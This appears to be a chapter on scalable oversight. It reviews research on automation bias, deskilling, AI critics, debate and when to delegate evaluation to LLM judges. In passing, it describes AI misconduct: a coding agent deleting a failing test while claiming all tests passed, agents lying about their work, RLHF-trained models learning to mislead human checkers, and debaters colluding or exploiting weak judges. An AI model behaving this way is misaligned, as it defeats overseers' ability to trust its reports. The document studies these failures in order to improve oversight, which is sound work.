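Correcting an AI judge's errors takes people who can label answers accurately without copying the judge, and working alongside AI assessors may make such people harder to find. An Overseer who would have caught a lie on her own may miss it because the judge passed the transcript. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated verdict without enough checking. If she leaves the reading to the judge for a year, she may get worse at it, which researchers call deskilling. A new colleague who relies on the judge from the first day may never learn to read transcripts well.

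These effects need different kinds of evidence. Researchers can detect automation bias in a single laboratory session, but to detect deskilling they have to follow people over time, and to detect a failure to learn they have to compare people who learned with AI to people who learned without it.

### Wrong answers from a chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three experiments on cognitive surrender, their term for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, which is deliberately handing a particular task to a tool such as a calculator. Their 1,372 participants worked on puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but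 most people first think it costs 10.

In the first experiment, 359 people each tried seven puzzles. Of these people, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give, at random, the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

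In the third experiment, 450 people had access to the chatbot for all but one puzzle. About half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. The table gives the share of puzzles that people solved, including those on which they chose not to consult the chatbot:

| | Without AI | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
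| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The chatbot's wrong answers therefore made people do worse than they would have alone. But the 79.8% figure overstates its influence, because people who worked alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to reach anyway. Shaw and Nave count every case of following a wrong answer as cognitive surrender, though some participants may have thought about the puzzle and made the same mistake themselves.

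Payment and feedback helped, though less than it first appears. They raised the share of the chatbot's wrong answers that people rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%, and Shaw and Nave conclude that payment and feedback reduce cognitive surrender. But they also made people much better at solving puzzles alone. Compared with working alone, wrong chatbot answers lowered people's accuracy by about 12 percentage points without payment and feedback, and by about 19 with them. The difference between the two drops could easily be chance, since each person did only one puzzle without AI. Still, there is no sign that careful, motivated people lose less accuracy when the AI is wrong.

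Time pressure made things worse. In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Those who consulted the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. Across the three experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

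Consulting the chatbot was still reasonable. In the first experiment, people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, compared with 46% for those without, even though it was wrong about half of the time. But their mistakes increasingly matched the chatbot's. This matters a great deal when a person's job is to catch the AI system's mistakes, though it hardly matters to someone who only wants an answer.

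### Confidence and self-assessment

People with access to the chatbot in the first experiment were also more confident in their answers, averaging 77% compared with 65% for people who worked alone. Their confidence didn't fall significantly when more of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Some of the increase was reasonable, because they solved more puzzles. If the ratings are read as estimates of the share of correct answers, people without AI overestimated themselves by about 20 points and people with AI by about 26, so about six of the 12 points of added confidence were overconfidence.

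The third experiment asked people to rate their confidence after each puzzle. Their confidence was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong, but each additional ten points went with 22% higher odds that their answer was correct. At that rate, an answer rated 50 points higher has about 2.7 times the odds of being right, which would raise a 50% chance to 73%. An Overseer who is to overrule a good judge whenever she feels sure needs her confidence to be a much better guide than that. In the earlier example where this policy worked, her odds of being right were about 17 times as high when she felt sure as when she didn't.

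Other research suggests that experience with AI doesn't prevent overconfidence. *Cognitive Debt*, an anonymous conference submission that reviews work on AI and thinking, reports a 2026 study by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI users at every skill level overestimated their performance, and those who knew more about AI were more overconfident. The same review describes a 2025 trial by METR, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools were from early 2025, so the slowdown may no longer apply. But the programmers' mistake about their speed suggests that people can also misjudge whether AI has improved their decisions.

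### When an explanation looks like thought

LLMs often write out their reasoning before they answer, in what developers call a chain of thought. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that showing this text to users encourages them to defer to the model. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A chain of thought has the form of human reasoning, with phrases about weighing evidence or revising an assumption.
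2. This form encourages people to think of the model as something that reasons and understands.
3. Once people see it that way, leaving a difficult judgement to it becomes a natural option.
4. They take that option if they also believe that the model knows more or reasons better than they do.

Lack and colleagues don't claim that seeing a model reason is enough to make people defer to it. People can reason too, but nobody would ask just anyone to calculate a dose of medicine. The belief that AI is superior must have another source, such as decades of claims that machines match or beat human experts. Lack and colleagues also worry that a user who sees a model reason well about one narrow task will assume it is competent at much broader ones.

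This is troubling because the text may not describe how the model reached its answer. Users often see only a summary written by a smaller model, or a label such as "analysing". Lack and colleagues also cite research suggesting that an explanation can increase trust even if its content is random. They conclude that developers should stop asking models to give users reasons for their outputs.

That recommendation goes too far for AI assessors. Suppose a judge passes a transcript and writes that the agent "carefully considered the user's interests". This sounds thoughtful, but the Overseer can't check it. If the judge instead writes that the agent deleted a file at step 14, she can look at step 14. Developers could keep the reasons that can be checked and drop the others.

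Shaw and Nave's chatbot explained every answer, right or wrong, so we can't tell from their results how much the explanations contributed. The argument still needs a direct test, such as an experiment that shows two groups of reviewers the same verdicts but gives only one group the reasons.

### Colonoscopy after three months with AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines a patient's bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

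Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. From then on, the tool was switched on or off depending on the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of about a fifth. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

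But AI may not be the cause. All four centres adopted the tool, so the study can't separate its effect from the effects of other changes that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result, but Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

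Another result fits the idea that the patients had changed. With the tool on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also lower than the 28.4% they had found without AI in the first period. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that doctors in earlier trials had also become worse at working without AI, which would have made the tools look more useful than they are. The study doesn't show which explanation is right.

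The fall was also uneven. The five female doctors' detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, and they account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. The 14 men's rate dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. The two centres with the highest rates beforehand had the largest falls, as often happens when an unusually good period is followed by an ordinary one. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

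Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost a skill, since three months is a short time to forget something practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that regular use of AI made the doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without it. Their attention might recover within days of removing the tool, whereas a lost skill would take retraining to regain.

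### Three years without a decline

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no deskilling over a much longer period. The study followed one centre from 2021 to 2023, with AI tools in half of its examination rooms, and compared 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 without it, matching the patients as closely as possible. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the tools arrived kept improving, even in examinations without AI. The other doctors neither improved nor declined in examinations without AI.

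This study is larger and longer than the Polish one, with 53 doctors according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), and is better evidence about what happens over years. However, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomes the result, points out that the study covered a single centre, included no beginners and had developers of the AI system on its research team. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, who might have improved faster.

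The two studies could both be right, since doctors could get worse in the first few months and then recover. Neither supports a confident claim that AI makes experienced doctors worse at their work. Budzyń and colleagues, replying to letters about their study, call it hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorously designed trials.

### When losing a skill does no harm

One of those letters argues that losing a skill isn't always a problem. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from what they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and pay more attention to other parts. The letter compares this to the use of calculators and autopilots. A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for growths might make sure the camera covers the whole lining of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues think this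 shift becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the tool is missing, working badly or misleading.

The principle is right. Few people suffer from being slow at long division, because calculators are everywhere and almost never wrong. It is harder to say whether the principle applies to the Polish doctors. They found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, after the tool arrived as before, which might mean that they were mainly missing growths that mattered less. But advanced adenomas were so rare that the study could not rule out a change of nearly half in either direction.

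People can establish that a calculator works without being good at arithmetic, for example by comparing it with other calculators. This check is less reliable for an LLM judge, which may share its mistakes with other LLMs, so at some point a person has to read transcripts and say what the correct verdicts are. An Overseer who has lost this ability may do no harm, but only if she can call on colleagues who still have it.

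### Learning to code with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people who were still learning a skill rather than people who might lose one they already had. They chose the subject partly because people need such skills to supervise AI. In their randomised trial, 52 software developers learned Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. They worked with or without an AI assistant, and then took a test on the library.

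Developers with an AI assistant averaged 50% on the test and those without one averaged 67%, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the score without AI, though headlines described it as 17% lower. That is about 0.74 standard deviations, so a typical developer with AI scored lower than roughly three-quarters of those without it. The group with AI was weaker at understanding concepts, reading code and finding faults, and wasn't significantly faster on average. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, so the result wasn't in their employer's commercial interest.

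How people used the assistant seemed to matter. InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026) reports that developers who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But the developers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or capable to begin with, so the result doesn't prove that asking questions protects learning. The trial was also small, and a test taken straight after a task can't show what people will remember months later.

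An AI assistant that prevents errors can also keep people from learning from them. The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* reports that developers without AI ran into many more errors specific to Trio, and that these errors apparently helped them grasp its main ideas. Byerly's beginner, who attempts a puzzle he will probably get wrong, is likewise building a skill he doesn't yet have.

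### Other evidence on learning

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar pattern in logic puzzles. Participants solved puzzles alone, then with the option of asking an AI for help, then alone again. People asked for help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Because asking was voluntary, those who asked may already have been struggling. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) likewise concludes that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding.

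Results outside the laboratory are more mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025, looking for a pattern in their practice records that suggests AI use. A stronger pattern was associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who also appeared on the rosters of two elite international competitions. Of the newer users who reached one of those competitions, the ones whose practice had shifted most towards the pattern tended to do better without AI. The study suggests that people who use AI to support their practice get through the qualifying rounds, while people who use it instead of practising don't. Another possible explanation is that talented programmers improve however they practise.

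AI can also help people improve. *Cognitive Debt* notes that human players of the board game Go began to explore neglected strategies after AI programs showed new ways to play. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that giving people feedback about their own thinking makes them leave less of it to LLM assistants, though that doesn't mean they learn more. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that in controlled experiments AI often improves immediate performance but leaves later unaided ability unchanged or worse, depending heavily on how people interact with it. It doesn't claim that AI is eroding learning at scale. Companies' usage records cover millions of people but don't measure what they learn, and the experiments that do measure learning involve far fewer people.

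### From puzzles and polyps to transcripts

The people in these studies were solving puzzles, writing code or examining patients, so any conclusion about reviewers of AI systems is partly a guess. Automation bias probably carries over best, because a reviewer who sees an AI judge's grade is in much the same position as someone who sees a chatbot's answer. She has more at stake than 20 cents, which should make her more careful. But participants in the third experiment also learned immediately whether each answer was right, and a reviewer usually doesn't, so she may benefit less from being careful than they did.

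In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the judge was right on 900, and the Overseer, working independently, disagreed with 70 of its 100 mistakes. If she instead saw each verdict before she started reading, and accepted about 93% of right verdicts and 80% of wrong ones, as participants did in the first puzzle experiment, she would disagree with only 20 of the mistakes, along with 63 correct verdicts. If someone who never erred then rechecked every disagreement, accuracy would rise from 90% to 92%, compared with 97% when she worked independently.

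These rates may not apply to reviewers. The chatbot gave wrong answers that people already found tempting, and a judge's mistakes may be easier to spot. But reviewers who know that a judge is usually right may check it less. An organisation could measure the effect by showing half of its reviewers the judge's grade before they read each transcript and the other half only afterwards. If it included transcripts it knew the judge had graded wrongly, it could compare how many of those mistakes each group caught.

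Hiding the AI's grade from a reviewer may not fully protect her independence. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment on breast cancer screening in which doctors detected less cancer when they expected AI support. A reviewer who knows that an AI judge will read the same transcript might also read it less closely, even if she writes down her verdict first.

The colonoscopy studies are harder to apply to people who review AI transcripts. Both doctors and reviewers search through a lot of material for something that usually isn't there. But the Polish doctors found adenomas in about a quarter of their patients, while a reviewer might read hundreds of transcripts without finding a serious violation. She would get little practice at recognising one even if she never used an AI judge. The doctors also had decades of experience, which no reviewer of AI agent transcripts has yet.

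For most Overseers, then, never acquiring the skill is probably a greater danger than losing it. The coding trial is the closest match to their work, since anyone who reviews a coding agent has to read code and find its faults. New models may also misbehave in new ways, so even an experienced reviewer has to keep learning, much as the developers in the trial had to learn an unfamiliar library. But the developers got error messages for some of their mistakes, and a beginner reading transcripts doesn't. Taking away the AI judge therefore wouldn't be enough to teach her, and somebody would also have to show her which verdicts she got wrong.

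## AI help that leaves the verdict to a person

An Overseer can use material from an AI system, such as a list of suspected flaws or the best case for each side, and still reach her own verdict. Researchers study such methods as part of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Deciding for herself gives the Overseer some practice in judging. But automation bias can still affect her, since people can follow a persuasive list of flaws as uncritically as they follow a grade.

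### Critique

Suppose a coding agent's log has 2,000 steps and ends with the claim that all the tests passed. A critic model reads the log and lists possible flaws, each with the step where it occurs. One item is that the agent deleted a failing test at step 1,140. A human overseer opens that step and either confirms the flaw or crosses it off. After checking every item, she decides whether the work is acceptable.

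She might have needed a day to find the deleted test, but she can confirm the deletion in a minute. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) gives a related reason for using critics, hypothesizing that in many fields spotting the flaws in a wrong statement is easier than verifying a right one. But the critic saves her time only on the flaws it lists. If it lists none, she has nothing to check, just as when a judge passes a transcript.

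The AI's choice of which flaws to list can also influence her. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small test in which four people rated a research paper on the basis of the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original conference ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are weak evidence, but they would cluster like this if the critique drew everyone's attention to the same issues. An Overseer who wants independent opinions from several reviewers should therefore collect them before anyone sees a shared list of flaws.

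When a critique is hard to check, somebody can critique the critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tried this with maths questions from China's university entrance exam. A small model answered 46.1% of them correctly. People who critiqued its answers were right 53.1% of the time, and people who critiqued critiques were right 56.3% of the time. But people at the later stages also saw more previous attempts, which could explain some of the gain.

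### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two equally capable models receive the same question, argue for opposite answers, and can reply to each other's arguments. A judge who knows less than they do, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks the answer that seems right. Developers can also train the models by rewarding the one the judge sides with.

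The method relies on the idea that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Suppose one model claims that the coding agent never opened a customer's file, and the other replies that it did so at step 1,312. The judge can check that step. If the first model says it was a different file with a similar name, its opponent can point to the file's full address. Each evasion adds a claim that must match the log, and the opponent can attack whichever claim matches it least. The judge might settle a question about 2,000 steps by reading three of them.

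This reasoning fails in several situations:

- *The opponent doesn't know the claim is false.* Two copies of one model may share the same mistaken belief, and then neither will challenge it. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) showed a benefit only when the debaters could classify answers better than the judge.
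- *The judge can't settle the deciding point.* A model can build an argument so long and tangled that its opponent knows it is wrong but can't say where. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.
- *The debaters don't really oppose each other.* *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) acknowledges that the simple form of debate assumes they will. Two models that both wanted a dangerous system released could agree to overlook its faults.
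- *The judge has a weakness that a liar can exploit.* If she is impressed by confident language or by claims that fit what she already believes, a model that trains on her decisions can learn to supply them.

The gap in ability between the overseer and the system also matters. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* compared oversight methods in four games. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate did best of these methods for a given gap, but all of them succeeded less often as the system became stronger.

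### Experiments up to 2024

Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained models to critique summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working without them. McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to critique computer code. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as mixed, because CriticGPT outperformed individual people but people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone. Finding more real flaws also meant inventing more false ones.

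Khan and colleagues (2024) ran debates in which the models could read a story and the judge could not. Human judges answered 88% of questions about the story correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive by selecting and revising their arguments, without further training. When a single adviser was made more persuasive, judges became less accurate. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) explain in *Confirmation bias* that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, including when those advisers argued for the wrong answer.

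Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker LLMs as judges on a wider range of tasks. When the debaters had no hidden text to quote, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge the question directly. Much of the benefit in Khan's experiment may therefore have come from quotations that gave the judge new information. Debate could help an Overseer who has no time to read a 2,000-step log, since she is in a similar position to Khan's judges. The evidence that it would help an Overseer who has read the log but can't follow the code is weaker, because she gets less from quotations.

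### Human judges in 2025 and 2026

Two newer studies tested debate on people who already had opinions about the subject. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether factual claims about the disease were true, before and after questioning either two opposed AI debaters or a single AI adviser. Carro and colleagues asked people to choose between two statements about technologies such as supersonic aircraft, then asked again after showing them a debate of three short rounds or letting them question a single adviser. In both studies, the single adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

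| Study | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate's main advantage was that it seldom led people to abandon a correct answer. In Carro and colleagues' study, about a fifth of people switched from wrong to right with either kind of help, but only 4% switched from right to wrong after a debate, compared with 22.5% after hearing from a single adviser. In Rahman and colleagues' study, people abandoned a correct answer about half the time when the single adviser argued against it.

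These gains are modest. Carro's debate group had 92 people, and its final score of 57.6% isn't clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The group also started lower than the 80 people with a single adviser, so it had more room to improve. People who began with a false general belief, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, improved most, from 20% to 44%, but most were still wrong at the end.

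People can also easily outperform a single adviser that is wrong half of the time. Recchia and colleagues ran a harder test, using a model that correctly answered 75% of questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. The 192 participants knew that it was usually right. They got 55% of the questions right alone and 71% after talking to the model, but would have got 75% by always accepting its answer. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no significant benefit overall, because they also moved less towards the model's answer in general.

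Carro and colleagues found that groups of people who had read the same debate were more accurate when they voted than when they discussed it. Each vote combined three people's answers, giving more weight to confident members. The voting groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion left accuracy almost unchanged and made everyone more confident.

Replacing the human judge with an LLM made the results less predictable. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. An Overseer therefore can't assume that a form of debate that helps human judges will also help an LLM judge.

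### Confidence in wrong answers

In Carro's study, people's average confidence rose from 57% to 73% after help from a single adviser, while their accuracy fell slightly. After a debate, confidence rose from 58% to 68% and accuracy improved, but a quarter of the answers people gave with at least 85% confidence after a debate were wrong.

Rahman and colleagues measured the same problem with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and someone who always claimed to be 50% sure would score 0.25. People scored 0.231 after a debate, slightly better than that baseline, and 0.335 after hearing from a single adviser, which is worse.

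Debate doesn't always make people's confidence more accurate, though. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, people who had read arguments for both answers had worse Brier scores than people who hadn't. In their second, participants searched online to check long answers from GPT-4 and became more confident in the answers, even wrong ones. Time and internet access therefore don't guarantee that people will catch an error.

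### Showing evidence or showing a verdict

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested what to show a person who checks an AI system's work. Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while the majority vote of unaided people was right on 80.6%. But people did better on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident. Using people's votes for those 280 and the checker's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

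The researchers then gave people different parts of the checker's output for the 280 difficult sentences. Search results with quoted evidence worked best. When the checker's own verdict was right, people who saw only this material were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0% and people without help scored 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86% when the verdict was right, but when it was wrong, people did significantly worse than those without help. A one-round debate made no clear difference in either case.

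Overall accuracy reached 91.3% with majority votes from people who saw the evidence. In a later round, the participants had more practice, and unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. But evidence no longer helped with the difficult sentences, and showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence score now made participants less accurate overall. An Overseer would need to keep testing whether her reviewers still benefit from the help.

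*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern with 122 questions on which a model was unsure. Seeing the model's two most likely answers helped people when the model was right but gave no meaningful benefit when it was wrong. Having people answer smaller parts of the question, without seeing the model's answers, avoided this imbalance.

Verdicts can still help people who would do badly alone. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for reviewing court cases in which the defendant never responded. Unaided people did worse than the assistant on every requirement they checked, but people using the assistant generally did better than either the assistant or unaided people. They caught most of its wrong recommendations, though they followed some, and its correct advice helped them more than its mistakes hurt them.

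### Persuasion with and without an opponent

Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Although nobody had told their models to mislead anyone, the training made them better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. After the training, people who had three to ten minutes to check an answer accepted wrong ones more often, by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming.

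This is a warning for debate, since rewarding a model for winning also rewards it for convincing the judge. But Wen's models had no opponent with a reason to expose their mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show that debate would fail in the same way. Research on training with debate has had mixed results. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which debaters became more accurate at maths but also learned to exploit the weaker LLM that judged them. They also cite Kenton and colleagues (2026), who found that training with debate reduced such exploitation compared with ordinary training on an AI model's feedback. The debaters in Carro's own experiments only followed instructions and weren't trained to win over a particular judge.

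*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about something else did. AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI systems that had to write messages of human length at human speed had no advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching.

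The AI systems seem to have won by making more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no connection with whether listeners felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Most of the effect faded within months, but an Overseer may have to decide on a release the same day.

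Hackenburg and colleagues' results show why a judge needs to hear from an opponent, since she probably won't notice false claims herself. They don't show that a false claim would beat a true one in a debate, because each listener heard only one side and most policy questions have no answer key. They also suggest that a human expert would be a poor opponent for an AI debater writing at full speed. Length could matter even between two AI systems, because a dishonest debater can make ten false claims in the space an honest one needs to refute three. Carro's results may not apply to longer debates, because the debaters had at most 100 words per turn.

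### One square to look at again

Byerly's Edward wouldn't have solved his Sudoku if Jen had dictated the whole grid to him. Suppose instead he puts a wrong number in one square and she only tells him to look at that square again. He still has to see which rule the number breaks and work out what belongs there. If she has picked the wrong square, he can discover that too. His success is mostly due to his own ability, although she deserves the credit for noticing the mistake. Achievement comes in degrees on Byerly's account, so Edward has achieved a little less than he would have alone and far more than if he had copied the answer.

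A critic's note about step 1,140 can work the same way. If the Overseer opens the log, sees that the agent deleted a test and works out that this made its final claim false, she has established the fault herself. But a hint reveals more of the answer when there are only two possible verdicts. Edward has up to eight other numbers to consider, whereas an Overseer who reads a list of flaws knows that the critic's verdict would probably be a fail. If she would have failed the model however weak the evidence was, the critic has in effect given her the answer.

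An organisation could find out which of these is happening by adding false criticisms to some of the lists. Reviewers who reject the false ones and confirm the real ones are using their own judgment. Jain's results suggest that the kind of help matters. People who saw only evidence benefited when the checker was right and did no worse when it was wrong, as one would expect if they were judging for themselves. People who also saw the verdict and reasoning were more likely to be right when the checker was right and wrong when it was wrong, so more of their success was due to the checker.

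In a debate, the judge gets a hint for each side, so she can't succeed just by following hints. If she checks the disputed steps and sees which side is right, the verdict is largely her achievement, even though the debaters found the steps, much as a sound verdict is a juror's achievement even though the lawyers collected the evidence. She achieves nothing by picking the model that writes better, even if it happens to be right.

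Suppose, however, that the Overseer passes a transcript based on a critic's list of five flaws, all of which she correctly rejects. She has made five sound judgments, but her conclusion that the other 1,995 steps are clean still depends on the critic. She has also practiced only checking reported flaws, so to stay good at finding them herself, she would have to read some logs before seeing any list.

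### What a reader needs in order to check the work

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that many systems ask people for approval without giving them what they would need to understand the decision. He gives the example of coding agents that ask a person to allow a command whose consequences nobody could assess in the time available. A fluent explanation doesn't solve this, because it may serve only to win approval. He proposes that an AI system record five things about every important choice. For an AI assessor that recommends passing the coding agent's work, the record might look like this:

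1. *Options.* Pass the work, fail it or send it to a specialist.
2. *Recommendation.* Pass.
3. *Rationale.* The agent deleted a test at step 1,140, but the user had asked for this at step 12.
4. *Confidence.* Medium, because the output of two commands is missing from the log.
5. *Falsifier.* If the request at step 12 was about a different test, the work should fail.

The Overseer can use the falsifier, the condition that would change the recommendation, to decide where to look. She can open step 12 and see which test the user meant. Lumbroso distinguishes between legible reasons, which a reader can identify; contestable reasons, which come with the conditions that would overturn them; and verifiable reasons, which can be checked against what the system does. An Overseer who can't read code may be able to contest a technical reason but need a colleague to verify it. Lumbroso also mentions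 a rule that every report should name what the system did not check, which would help with steps no critic has flagged.

An AI system could fill in all five fields with plausible inventions, so Lumbroso proposes a test. Someone who has seen only the record predicts how the recommendation would change if a particular fact were different. The tester then gives the same model the original task twice, once unchanged and once with that fact altered, without the record both times. In this example, the tester would remove the user's request from step 12. If the assessor still recommended a pass, the request might not have been its real reason. The model might also be unstable or have lacked some context, so a failed prediction is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove the record false.

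Lumbroso supports the proposal with examples from his own projects and no controlled comparison, so nobody yet knows how much such records would improve people's verdicts. When people see the records probably matters too. He cites 2021 research that found people rely less on wrong AI advice if they have to decide before seeing it, although they like this arrangement less. That is another reason for an Overseer to reach her own verdict first. She also needs the log itself, because Lumbroso's test shows only whether the record predicts what the assessor will do, and an assessor that had misread step 12 could still pass.

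## When handing over assessment is justified

An Overseer with a good critic can reach some verdicts herself, but she can't read 100,000 transcripts. She has to let an LLM judge assess most of them or leave most unassessed. The fair comparison is therefore between the judge and what people could do in the time they have. A judge that is worse than a skilled person on any single transcript can still find far more faults across all of them.

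### What a judge finds by reading everything

Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 transcripts contain a fault, such as an agent lying about its work. An AI judge reads them all and catches 80% of the faults. A skilled person would catch 95% of the faults in the transcripts she reads, but in a month she has time for only 1,000, which she picks at random.

| | Judge | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts read | 100,000 | 1,000 |
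| Faults in those transcripts | 1,000 | about 10 |
| Share of those faults caught | 80% | 95% |
| Faults found | 800 | 9 or 10 |

To find 800 faults alone, she would have to read about 84,000 transcripts, which would take seven years. She would do better to read the transcripts the judge flags. If the judge also flags 1% of the clean transcripts, it will produce 1,790 flags, 990 of them false alarms. She could read all the flagged transcripts in about seven and a half weeks and confirm 760 faults. In the same time, she would find about 17 faults by reading randomly chosen transcripts.

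An Overseer has most reason to hand over the reading to an AI judge when she needs to find individual faults, either to repair them or because a single serious one would stop the release. The judge is much less useful if she only wants to know how common faults are. If she reads 1,000 random transcripts and finds ten faults, the rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%. An Overseer who would accept any rate below 5% can then decide without the judge.

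### Five conditions

The judge in this example catches 80% of faults because the example says so. A real Overseer has to find out how good her judge is and what happens when it fails. She is justified in handing over the reading if five conditions hold:

1. The judge has a good record on cases like these.
2. Its errors are sufficiently independent of the errors of the model it assesses.
3. The faults it misses would do tolerable harm.
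4. The Overseer has a working way to find misses.
5. People who could take over are still available.

Lange's four grounds for withholding deference concern a particular verdict, whereas these conditions concern whether to give the judge the job at all.

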